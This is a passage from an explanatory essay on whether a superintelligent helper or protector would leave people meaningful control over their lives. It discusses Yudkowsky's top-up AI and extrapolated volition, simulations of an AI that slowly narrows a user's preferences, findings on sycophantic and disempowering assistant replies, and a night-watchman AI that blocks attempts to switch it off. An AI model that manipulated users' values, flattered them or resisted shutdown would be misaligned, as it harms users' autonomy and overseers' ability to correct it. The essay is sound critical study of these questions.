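The example also concerns only money. As another reader pointed out, if she works, she gets a career and a tiny gift, and if she doesn't, she gets a fortune and years of idleness. She decides between two very different lives, with different skills, friends and memories. To control her whole life, the helper would need targets for many other things, such as whom she married and how her children turned out.

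### Whether her work made a difference

Yudkowsky presents the dispute as a conversation between two views of a woman who receives 250 dollars from an AI and ends up with a million. On the first view, she made 99.975 per cent of the money, because the AI left after giving her the 250 dollars, and she would have had only that if she had then done nothing. On the second view, the AI would have foreseen her laziness and given her the full million, so no decision of hers could have changed the total.

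The two views differ in what stays fixed if she chooses differently. In the first, the gift stays at 250, so *F* = *x* + 250 and each dollar she earns raises *F* by a dollar. In the second, the gift changes with the AI's prediction, so *F* is always 1,000,000.

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very reliable predictor. A person can take a closed box alone or with an open box that holds 1,000 dollars. The predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected her to leave the open one, and otherwise left it empty. Some say she should take both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed. Others say she should take only the closed box, because people who do that end up rich. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box. People who hold the second view about the gift reason the same way, treating the person's decision as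 settling what the AI predicted.

Someone who would take both boxes might therefore conclude that the top-up AI controls very little. But the two views differ only because the gift comes first. If the AI instead made up any shortfall at the end of the year, it wouldn't need to predict anything, and her work wouldn't affect the total on either view. A helper that watched over someone for life could always step in later, so the worry about such a helper doesn't depend on solving Newcomb's problem.

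Another reader of *Free to Optimize* defended the first view by comparing what she has with what she would have earned if the AI hadn't existed, a difference of 250 dollars. That is a sensible measure of how much the AI helped, but not of how much it controlled. For example, a safety net that never catches an acrobat all season doesn't help her, but it still determines how far she could fall.

### Why the helper's reasons matter

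Suppose an AI gives her $1,000,000 because it wants her to have exactly $1,999,750. She earns $999,750, and everything happens just as it did with the flat gift. But if she had been going to earn only $500,000, this AI would have given her $1,499,750. On the second view, her work again made no difference. She controlled the total when the gift was flat but not with this AI, even though both AIs did the same thing.

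Supporters of the first view find this alarming. An AI meant to help people would have to get good results through acceptable actions and also reach its decisions by the right kind of reasoning. A detail of a hidden algorithm could make someone's life worse even if it never changed anything she experienced.

Yudkowsky replies that people do care how some things come about. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't mind an AI finding the cure instead, but he does mind whether he or an AI makes his own life go well, and he thinks a helper should respect that. He adds that an AI's reasoning usually shows in what it does, since an AI would hardly have chosen to give exactly $250 unless it was aiming at a million dollars.

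One reader put the point more simply, saying that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. This removes much of the mystery, because people already judge an insurance policy by what it would pay after a fire that may never happen, and they don't need to understand the insurer's software to do so. This view also fits Harris's example of the woman whose passport was secretly cancelled, since her loss lies in what would happen if she tried to travel.

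She still couldn't see what the AI would have done if she had chosen differently, because she sees only the gift that followed her actual choice. People might discover a crude target by comparing notes. For example, ten thousand people with very different careers would soon work out why they had all finished the year with exactly a million dollars. But if the AI chose a separate target for each person, the totals would look like ordinary variation. People would need to know the AI's policy in advance, and Yudkowsky's remedy would make that easier.

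### A world with better rules

The remedy grew out of a legal doctrine, *stare decisis*, which requires courts to follow earlier decisions. As a boy, Yudkowsky had an Orthodox Jewish education and resented the idea that medieval rabbis were always wiser than modern ones. He assumed that the doctrine rested on the same respect for the past, and was impressed to learn that its standard justification is predictability. People who know how courts will rule can sign contracts and make plans. The law doesn't have to produce the best result in every case, as long as it lets people work towards results of their own.

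He would like powerful helpers to work in a similar way. If anything resembled a god, he says, people would pray to it. But nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. Engineers learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. A helper could therefore give people a world with better rules that are stable and understandable enough to plan around, and otherwise leave them alone.

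In *31 Laws of Fun*, his advice for imagining a good future, Yudkowsky suggests that the rules should be the same for everyone. He also describes a world where the penalties for mistakes are more proportionate. Someone who touched a hot stove would still get a painful blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they looked away for two seconds. Like the guaranteed minimum, this would limit how badly things could go while leaving most choices with real effects.

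In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictures a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanishes when people no longer need it. He wouldn't program this future into an AI directly, because he thinks the AI's values should come from what humanity would want on reflection, an idea known as extrapolated volition.

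Shared rules would make it hard to control individuals, because one set of rules for eight billion people is too blunt to steer each of them to a chosen result. One reader drew a parallel with welfare payments, saying he would much rather receive a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide how much he deserved or whether the money might make him lazy. Another pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued for predictable law. The experiment with student visitors also gives the idea some support, since residents who only knew when to expect a visit did about as well as those who controlled it.

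But a court that puts consistency first will repeat its mistakes, as another reader complained. If a helper could prevent nearly all serious harm, its consistency could have terrible consequences. Suppose a child is trapped in a new kind of machine that the rules don't cover. If the helper keeps to the rules, she dies, although it could easily save her. If it makes an exception, other people will start asking for exceptions too. A new rule would protect the next child but not this one. Yudkowsky claims only that any alternative should be at least as good as stable rules, not that stable rules are the best possible form of help.

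### Rules that need judgement

A reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that good rules for human life could work as gravity does, without anyone applying them. Such rules would have to refer to complicated matters such as injury and consent, and might become so complex that they would "effectively require intelligence". People could then still end up living in a world run by an alien mind.

One reply in the same discussion was that complicated reasoning can still be easy to predict. A judge's thinking is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but most people find the judge easier to predict because the judge thinks much as they do. Another reply was that people need to understand the rules, not the process that produced them. Both replies are reasonable, but existing law shows how hard it would be to make a system predictable and its rules understandable. Yudkowsky gives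 modern legal systems a "low Fail" because no one could know all the regulations, let alone plan around them.

Applying a rule against serious violence would take judgement, because a surgeon's incision differs from a knife attack mainly in intention and consent. But applying a rule is different from choosing a result. A football referee makes hundreds of judgements without wanting any particular score. If he secretly wanted a draw and favoured whichever team was behind, the players' efforts would count for little. A protective AI could be like an honest referee, but people might struggle to tell whether it was, especially if it was much cleverer than them.

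Even a system that did nothing after choosing the rules could control people's lives if it predicted well enough. It might compare a billion sets of rules, work out how everyone would live under each, and pick the set that made a certain man become a doctor. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky rejects "any optimization pressure applied to individual lives", which would rule this out. The system would have to choose rules for their general effects and ignore what they would do to particular people, though nobody could easily check that it had.

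### People who don't want to make their own flutes

Yudkowsky's ideal appeals most to people who want to live by their own strength. He writes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors whittled their own flutes and wove their own baskets, and that a good future should likewise let people do interesting things for themselves. Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, replies that people differ. She might want to play the flute now and leave whittling until "century seventeen". She plans to try making butter one day, but is glad she doesn't have to do it before she can scramble eggs. She also points out that hunter-gatherers ate food other people had caught and listened to music other people played.

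Alicorn dislikes artificial difficulty most of all. She would resent an AI that could easily solve her problem but made her struggle with it, as she resented busywork at school. Unless the AI deceived people, they would know that somebody was to blame for whatever they weren't allowed to have. This weakens the comparison with gravity. A man who falls off a ladder can't blame anyone for gravity, but in an improved world he could blame whoever decided that ladders should still be dangerous.

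She also suggests that different people might do better under different rules, which counts against giving everyone the same ones. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment on her post that Yudkowsky's list is meant to help readers notice what is wrong with imaginary utopias, and was never a set of rules for an AI to enforce. That fits Yudkowsky's refusal to build his own preferences into an AI, but anyone who did set up a world with better rules would still have to decide how much help to offer people as different as Alicorn and Yudkowsky.

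Their preferences conflict less than they seem to. If Alicorn asks for a flute, she gets one, but she could have asked for a drum and got that instead. The result depends on her choice, though not on her skill with a knife. With the top-up AI, the result would be the same whatever she did. So someone who doesn't want to live by her own strength can still object to the top-up AI. A helper can be very generous without making her choices pointless, as long as it waits for her to ask.

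Help on request could still spoil things for people who want a challenge. Yudkowsky thinks an easy way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who refuses the easy way. This isn't always true, since people run marathons when they could take a bus, and a few climb Everest without bottled oxygen. He is more convincing about work that people do because others need it. A doctor who trained for ten years might take little pride in a diagnosis if her patient could have instantly got a better one from the helper.

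*Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* goes much further than Yudkowsky in defending autonomy. It claims that creating superintelligent agents would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe even if they had the right aims.

### Whether optimisation coerces more than physics does

Several recent essays defend a superintelligence that works in the background. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares it to physics, which governs every detail of what people do without coercing them. A superintelligence that aimed to avoid coercion could likewise shape the whole world while people's decisions and their consequences remained their own.

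*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* adds that people don't lose control of an action just because something else can predict it or carries it out for them. An earlier essay, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, describes a hypothetical AI that shows someone a formal proof of what she will do next. She can ignore it and do something else, which would make the proof wrong.

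Yudkowsky would accept much of this. In *Free to Optimize*, he rejects the idea that physical determinism takes away a person's control. She is part of the physical world, so if she determines her future at all, she does so through physics. He objects instead to an AI that looks over her alternatives and picks an outcome before she can choose.

The laws of physics don't steer anyone's life toward a particular outcome. If a person works less this year, nothing in those laws will make up her lost income. A reader of the earlier essay argued that a superintelligence could control people's decisions by controlling their circumstances. Similarly, someone who puts a kettle on a stove makes the water boil without directing every molecule. Another critic worried that a person might keep acting for her own goals while something outside her had arranged for those actions to serve its goals instead.

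People also can't hand their decisions over to physics. A reader of *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* expected people to defer to a superintelligence and so never develop skills such as controlling short-term urges. The reply was that the essay addresses a different worry, that human decisions would become unnecessary, so the reader's objection still stands.

The essays do set a limit on influence. They hold that if a superintelligence rewrites someone's brain or manipulates her strongly enough, the original person is no longer there, so the resulting decisions aren't hers. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* suggests working out her real decisions by considering all the lives she might have led, except those in which something changed her in this way. This is a plausible account of brainwashing, but it doesn't settle milder cases.

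One commenter imagined a superintelligence that finds a woman a husband by making a self-driving car bump into hers when she and the other car's owner are both ready to meet someone. The commenter saw this as a fancier version of seating two single friends together at dinner. The superintelligence hasn't changed her mind for her, and she may fall in love for good reasons of her own. Whether she still controls her future depends on what would have happened if she had disliked him. A friend who seated them together would probably have given up. If the superintelligence would have kept arranging meetings until she married him, she could have delayed the marriage but not prevented it.

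## A system that acts on what the population wants

A system that governs a whole population has to work out what that population wants, even though people often say one thing, do another and later regret both. A helper that waits for requests can assume each person wants what she asks for.

Suppose the residents of a town tell pollsters that they value their local shops, but they buy nearly everything online. A system that followed the values they profess would protect the shops, while one that followed the values their behavior shows would let the shops close. A system that followed the values they would hold after reflection would have to predict what they would decide if they saw the shops' accounts and spent a month thinking about what sort of town they wanted.

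Each approach has a weakness. People may claim to hold a value because it sounds respectable or because the claim demands nothing of them. Conduct shows what people will make sacrifices for, but it also reflects habit, temptation and lack of money. For example, a smoker who has tried to quit six times still buys cigarettes every day. Nobody can observe what people would think after ideal reflection, so anyone who claims to act on it could be passing off their own opinions as everyone else's.

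The loss-of-autonomy argument makes most sense if the system acts on the values people profess or hold on reflection. People who value peace sometimes hit each other, and a system that learned only from behavior would count each punch as evidence that they valued peace less.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes how a superintelligence might act on reflective values. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls this choice Fred's decision. Fred's "volition" is what he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was, so giving him box A doesn't help him.

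To apply this idea to humanity, the system would model people's minds. It would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed.

Fred also decides to kill a man called Steve. He says Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his own plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, so a system that stopped the murder would arguably be doing what Fred himself wanted.

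A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent, so agreement doesn't mean a simple majority. The system would also give less weight to predictions that were uncertain or that a person's present self would struggle to understand. Fred would accept the point about the boxes as soon as someone explained it, but he might not understand the wishes of his far wiser future self.

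### Safeguards against overriding people

Yudkowsky wanted the system to be reluctant to push people towards something and to respond readily to objections. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. The system shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

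This rule protects people from a system that tries to improve them, but much less from one that stops them from doing things. Preventing harm mostly means saying no, and the rule makes that easier. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky made the rule optional. He worried that if every change needed wide agreement, humanity might find it too hard to replace the programmers' first design.

Other safeguards limit how much the system does. It should keep options open where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet. If its predictions become too chaotic, it should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing. Yudkowsky suspected that people would want only "emergency first aid" from it, and he expected direct votes to replace its predictions as people grew wiser. If people would reject the whole arrangement on reflection, the system should replace itself with something they would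 prefer or switch off.

Yudkowsky also considered an outside check, in which a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge" could look at the predicted outcome before the final launch and approve or reject it. The programmers could switch the system off but could not steer it towards a result they liked. However, a judge today might reject a good future because it looked shocking. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had seen the America of 2000.

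After launch, the programmers would have no special role, and nobody else would have an off switch. Yudkowsky says the rules would change if people screamed, or predictably would scream later. But the system would decide how much each scream counted, so people would still live under the kind of power Pettit calls domination.

Yudkowsky holds human helpers to a stricter standard. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thinks a genie is different, because warning Fred that his wish was deadly and then granting it anyway would be little better than murder. That is a good reason for a powerful system to refuse some requests, but a weaker reason for it to interfere with what Fred does on his own.

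### Falling short of sincere values

Price and Vold argue that safety requires machines that behave better than the people who build them. Humans are tribal and easily ignore the suffering of strangers. If a tribe taught its AI that some suffering doesn't matter, even that tribe couldn't safely trust it. But a machine that cared about everyone might stop people from favouring their own group, and Price and Vold ask whether anyone is ready for "sanctimonious silicon curtailing our options".

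A mother may sincerely believe that every child deserves the same chance of a place at a good school, and still ask a friend on the admissions board to favour her son's application. A system that enforced her professed values would block the favour, while one that learned from people's conduct would allow it, along with everyone else's favours. Her reflective values could support either outcome, because on reflection she might decide that she had behaved badly, or that parents may do a little extra for their own children.

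Even if the mother would condemn the favour on reflection, she might not want a machine to block it. People can hold a standard without wanting anyone to enforce it on them. A man who thinks he should read more may be glad of a reminder but furious if his television won't turn on. So a faithful system would have to identify both people's values and which of those values they would let it enforce. Mill's harm principle helps distinguish these two cases, because the mother's favour could take a place from another child, while the man's television watching harms nobody else.

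People sometimes act better than their professed values. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is a sin, but he helps him anyway. A machine that held Huck to his professed values would have sent Jim back. People who reflected on what Huck did would probably have approved, but someone has to break a bad rule before others can learn from the example.

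Price and Vold see a small version of this problem in health care. An AI that allocated a hospital's resources might be fairer and more efficient than the present system, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. That discretion isn't worth protecting when a doctor uses it to move a golf partner up the waiting list, but it also lets her help a patient whose circumstances the rules didn't foresee. The hospital would therefore need some way for doctors to challenge the AI's decisions.

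### Minorities with different values

Some people may not share the values of most of the population. Suppose nearly everyone wants the system to save lives, but a Jehovah's Witness bleeding after a car crash refuses a transfusion because he believes God forbids it. Doctors in many countries must respect a competent adult's refusal, but a system that acted only on the majority's values would give him the blood.

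Following the man's own reflective values might not protect him either, because the system has to predict what he would want if he knew more. If it treats his belief about God as a factual mistake, it will handle his refusal as it handled Fred's request for box A. Yudkowsky thinks believers have nothing to fear if their scriptures are right, since better-informed people would agree with them. That won't reassure a believer who doubts that the system could recognise a religious truth.

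Yudkowsky admitted that a majority might treat a minority much worse than this. If only 20 per cent of people cared about kindness, the other 80 per cent might vote to exclude them, or to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility". He still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because the programmers would be imposing their own values on humanity. He thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expected humanity's reflective wishes to produce a bill of rights later.

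Yudkowsky rejects starting with a system that follows each person's own volition, because a collective system could later become an individual one, but an individual system could not change the rules for everyone. He also thinks starting this way would settle too early who counts as an individual. For example, an infant's own wishes might not include growing into an adult human.

His point about keeping options open is reasonable when nobody knows which design is best. But the collective system could close off options too. If the majority excluded the minority from future decisions, the minority couldn't vote to reverse the exclusion, and the majority would have little reason to.

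A minority in a democracy can also try to change people's minds. Under Yudkowsky's plan, the system would already have predicted how the argument would end. He says people don't have to agree with the result, but he guesses that the system should not reveal its reasoning, so that people work out their own philosophies. This might protect independent thought, but it would give the minority no reasoning to criticise.

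### If the population values autonomy

People who value their autonomy could expect a system that shared all their values to protect it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he argues against giving an AI a short list of moral commandments. The AI wouldn't protect any value missing from the list, so it might keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. He mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and death but disregard their freedom.

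Such a system would still have to balance safety against autonomy. Suppose a ban on solo mountain climbing would save fifty lives a year. Most people don't climb and would accept the ban for a small gain in safety, while devoted climbers would accept considerable danger to keep climbing. If the system gave safety and freedom the same relative weight for everyone, the climbers could lose a central part of their lives because most other people wouldn't miss it.

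The system could instead use each climber's own view of the risk, which works well because climbers mostly endanger themselves. It can't do the same for fast drivers, because they also endanger other people. Drivers and pedestrians need a common rule, and some of them will dislike it.

The answer also depends on how the system treats autonomy. If it tries to increase autonomy overall, it might lock up a violent man before he has hurt anyone, because his victims would lose more choices than he would. If it must respect each person's autonomy, it must sometimes let people make fatal decisions, and it will no longer prevent nearly all serious harm. Most people probably want something in between, like the participants in the experiments on control who gave up some, but not all, of their earnings to make a decision themselves.

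A population that passed on its love of autonomy to the system would still face a trade-off, though it might well be a good one. A system that gave autonomy a lot of weight could stop murders but leave climbers alone. People would have good reason to accept such a system, but they would depend on it to apply that weight as they intended.

### Making people easier to satisfy

A system that acts on people's values may also change those values. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that a system designed to satisfy people's intentions will tend to simplify those intentions.

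Suppose a man wants to learn the violin, write a novel and watch comedies. Comedies are by far the easiest to supply. If the system's suggestions gradually leave him wanting only comedies, it will satisfy him almost every time. He may not notice the change. As Mitelut and colleagues explain, people feel in control when the results of their actions match their intentions, and they can feel this without knowing where the intentions came from.

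Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency by the goals open to her. Let *f*(*g*) be how much a goal *g* contributes to her long-term well-being, given whether she can achieve it. Her total agency is *F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … for all her goals. An ordinary system that follows intentions picks the action it predicts she will approve of most. They want it to add a second score for how much agency each action would leave her and, ideally, everyone else affected.

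With a simple total, a large gain in one goal could hide the loss of another. To prevent this, the value of any goal that has shrunk is multiplied by a penalty factor. As written, this factor has no effect when a goal disappears completely. If the factor is 0.5, a goal that falls in value from 10 to 8 counts as only 4, so the penalty takes away an extra 4. But a goal that falls from 10 to 0 counts as 0 with or without the penalty. Subtracting an amount that grows with the loss would fix this.

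Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person repeatedly chose among four options. In the first simulation, one option gave a reward of 1 every time, the second gave 4 a quarter of the time, the third gave 10 a tenth of the time, and the fourth gave 100 one time in a hundred. The average reward was 1 for each, so no option was better than the others. The simulated person chose at random 10,000 times while an AI estimated the value of each option. Because of luck, the AI ranked the options first 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively, instead of 25 per cent each.

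In the next simulation, the value the person placed on each of the four options drifted at random, as tastes might change over a lifetime. Without an AI, she kept choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated she valued most and slightly raised that option's value to her. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influence. After 10,000 steps, she was choosing one option almost every time, though she collected more reward than she had without the AI.

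Such a small nudge can matter because random changes mostly cancel out. If each random change moved a value one unit up or down, 10,000 of them would typically leave it about 100 units from where it started. The same number of nudges of 1/200 of a unit, always in the same direction, would add up to 50 units.

An AI that knew only the person's original values still narrowed her choices, but less. A firm limit on how far the AI could lower an option's value preserved her options much better. The researchers call this result trivial because the limit blocks the problem directly.

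The simulation's main weakness is that the researchers programmed the AI to nudge the person, so the AI didn't discover that changing the person's tastes would make its job easier. The result therefore shows that a weak, steady influence can narrow someone's choices, but it doesn't support the researchers' stronger claim that systems built to satisfy intentions will necessarily exert such an influence. Another weakness is that the simulated person never gets bored and has no friends to recommend anything else.

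Still, the model shows a problem with judging a system by whether it shares the population's values. The two may agree because the system learned from the people, or because the people gradually came to want what the system supplied. Telling which happened would require a record of what people wanted before the system began advising them.

### How people use AI assistants

Millions of people already ask AI assistants what to believe and what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

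The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message the assistant had written. AI models did the rating, and in a test more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's. In the table, the rate for actions in the third column comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the other figures come from the study.

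| What the conversation could distort | A severe example | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
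| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate. The researchers think the true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not come back to tell the assistant.

The low averages partly reflect the many conversations about software, where fewer than 1 per cent had moderate or severe potential. The figure was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent for health. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later told the assistant things like "it wasn't me".

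Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

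These ratings are a kind of behavior, and they can differ from what people would think on reflection. A governing system that learned from them might record a man's pleasure at a clever message to his former wife and miss his shame the next morning. But training doesn't have to make an assistant worse in this way. The researchers tested a model of human preferences, of the kind developers use in training, on 360 artificial prompts. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

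The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or a different group may have started leaving ratings. As assistants improve, fewer people may complain about simple failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

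The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these users would have judged better alone or with a friend's advice. It covers one company's assistant and analyzes each conversation separately. The paper's first two authors worked at Anthropic, which acknowledges that AI companies often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves. The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes most lost skills, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars because one has GPS. The figures are therefore weak evidence about people's capacity to choose.

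*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a more direct test of the effect on judgement. The researchers gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, choosing questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never said "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people more careful, but those with AI still declined much less often than those without it.

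Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* reports a similar result from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. In their experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. People could therefore spot some bad advice, but not much. Both experiments deliberately included wrong answers, so they measure how people respond to errors, not how often ordinary users are misled.

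Flattery can affect people's relationships as well as their beliefs. In experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with an AI that took their side became less willing to resolve it. They also trusted that AI more than one that didn't flatter them, and said they were more likely to use it again. The flattering AI mentioned the other person less often, which may explain part of the effect.

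All this research concerns advice. A user who dislikes an assistant's advice can ignore it or ask someone else, but a citizen couldn't do that with a system that had the power to stop her. The rate of 1 in 1,300 is therefore not an estimate of how often a governing system would mislead people. Such a system might mislead them less often if its designers trained it on people's considered judgements instead of their immediate approval, or more often because people would have no rival system to compare it with.

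Asking citizens whether they were satisfied wouldn't be enough to show that a system acts on what they want, since people can approve of advice that has misled them. A governing system would also face many questions without a verifiable answer, such as how much danger a climber may accept. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that most research on how people rely on AI for decisions uses tasks with a verifiable answer. It adds that people who increasingly defer to AI may feel less ownership of their judgements and actions, though these effects remain unclear.

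## A protector limited to stopping violence and seizures of power

A protector with a narrow enough mandate wouldn't have to work out what people want from life. It could stop wars, mass killings and attempts to take over the world, and leave marriages, jobs, religions and bad habits alone. Of all the ways to use a superintelligence for protection, this one probably has the best chance of leaving people with meaningful choices. Whether it would depends largely on what counts as violence and on whether people could later change or end the mandate.

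### The night watchman

In 2025 an AI alignment researcher posted *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) on the forum LessWrong. The author assumes that people have learned to build AI systems they can trust, but the world is still dangerous. The United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, and whichever falls behind might start a nuclear war rather than let the other win. If powerful AI is widely available instead, a small group might release an engineered virus.

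The rival powers would therefore agree to build one superintelligence to keep the peace. They would write down its duties together and watch its training closely, so that no country could secretly make it loyal to itself. It would stop:

- invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism
- the creation of rival superintelligences that might threaten the peace, by blocking their training or auditing them
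- attempts to switch it off or change its aims, except by a procedure agreed in advance
- early decisions that later generations couldn't undo, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, or one country's claim to a large part of space
- underhanded tactics in negotiations between countries, such as extortion

National police and courts would still deal with one-off murders. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would warn the Russian government that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

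The author calls this a first step because it leaves the largest questions for later. Countries might one day form a world government by consent, much as the American states did, and the night watchman wouldn't stop them. People with more time and far better AI advisers could then decide how to share out the resources of space.

One reader asked why anyone who could build a trustworthy superintelligence would limit it to stopping violence and seizures of power, when they could tell it to make people flourish. The best answer is that rival governments can agree on a limited mandate more easily, because they disagree about what flourishing is but nearly all want to avoid nuclear war.

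An agreement could still harm people outside it. The author suggests that the powers might have to exempt an invasion of Taiwan to get China to sign. The author would regret this but is optimistic about compromise in general, because the American states agreed on a constitution despite their dispute over the slave trade. That constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The compromise suited the states, but the people on the slave ships had no part in it, and the Taiwanese might be in a similar position.

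### Nozick's minimal state

The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the night-watchman state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His minimal state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. It may not tax the rich to help the poor or stop adults from ruining their own health. Nozick later described several layers of ethics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that in 2001 he still thought a society should enforce only the first layer, a set of rights against interference.

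Nozick thought such a state could also be inspiring. He lists people as different as Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor and the chess champion Bobby Fischer, and doubts that any one society would suit them all. His utopia is therefore a framework in which anyone can found a community and try to attract members. A commune could require equal sharing, and a religious village could restrict what its members read, but the central authority could not impose either rule on everyone. The authority would stop communities from invading each other, settle disputes between them, and enforce each person's right to leave.

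Nozick says this framework is equivalent to the minimal state. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas disagrees. There is at least one good reason to doubt the equivalence. A woman who has spent her whole life in a strict commune and owns nothing needs more than legal permission to leave. She needs bus fare, somewhere to sleep, and some idea that other places exist. Nozick accepts that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but a state that made sure they did would probably need inspectors and perhaps schools.

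The night watchman would do for countries roughly what Nozick's authority does for communities, but its listed duties don't include protecting the right to leave. It would keep a man safe from foreign armies, but he still couldn't leave his country if his government refused him a passport.

### The case for a single protector

Nozick describes many communities under one authority. A sceptic might prefer many authorities, so that nobody has a master. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) uses Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* to give two arguments against having many authorities. Most people in the novel live as software in independent communities called polises.

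He first argues that if every community has its own superintelligence, one of them will eventually attack the rest. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, for example, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63 per cent after a hundred of them and 95 per cent after three hundred.

The second argument assumes that defence is stronger than attack, so aggressors can't conquer anyone. In what Yudkowsky calls a "hell polis", a cruel ruler could then create trillions of conscious beings and torture them behind defences no rescuer could break.

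Yudkowsky therefore thought a friendly superintelligence would probably become a "Sysop" (system operator), acting as a single operating system for the solar system. People could do almost anything they liked. Someone could shape the matter she owned however she wished, but if she tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, she would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he uses it to show that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness, or intrusiveness".

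But even this protector might need rules beyond a ban on violence. People who can copy themselves in seconds could soon use up the resources everyone needs to live. Yudkowsky suggests dividing the solar system equally among the six billion people then alive, and requiring anyone who creates a new person to give that person enough computing power to live on. He offers this only as evidence that the problem has a solution. Still, a system designed to prevent torture and murder would then also restrict having children to people with enough computing power to give them.

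Yudkowsky treats objections to the Sysop as factual claims. If no single entity can be trusted with power, he argues, a friendly AI would discover this and choose another arrangement. This is a reasonable response to worries about corruption or relying on a single system, but it doesn't answer Pettit's objection, which applies even to a protector that behaves perfectly.

### A drone for one killer, robots for everyone

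Two works of fiction show how differently a powerful protector can treat ordinary life. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superhuman machines called Minds look after a rich civilisation, the Culture. Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture* that it began as a loose federation of ships and habitats, formed to gain independence from powerful states and companies.

The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* recounts a scene from *The Player of Games* in which a foreigner asks whether the Culture forbids anything. Gurgeh, the hero, says it has no written laws and hardly any crime. A murderer would be "slap-droned", meaning a small intelligent robot would follow him and make sure he never killed again. *why culture wins* (2018) notes that the offender can't refuse the drone, and that a society with such drones has little need for a criminal justice system.

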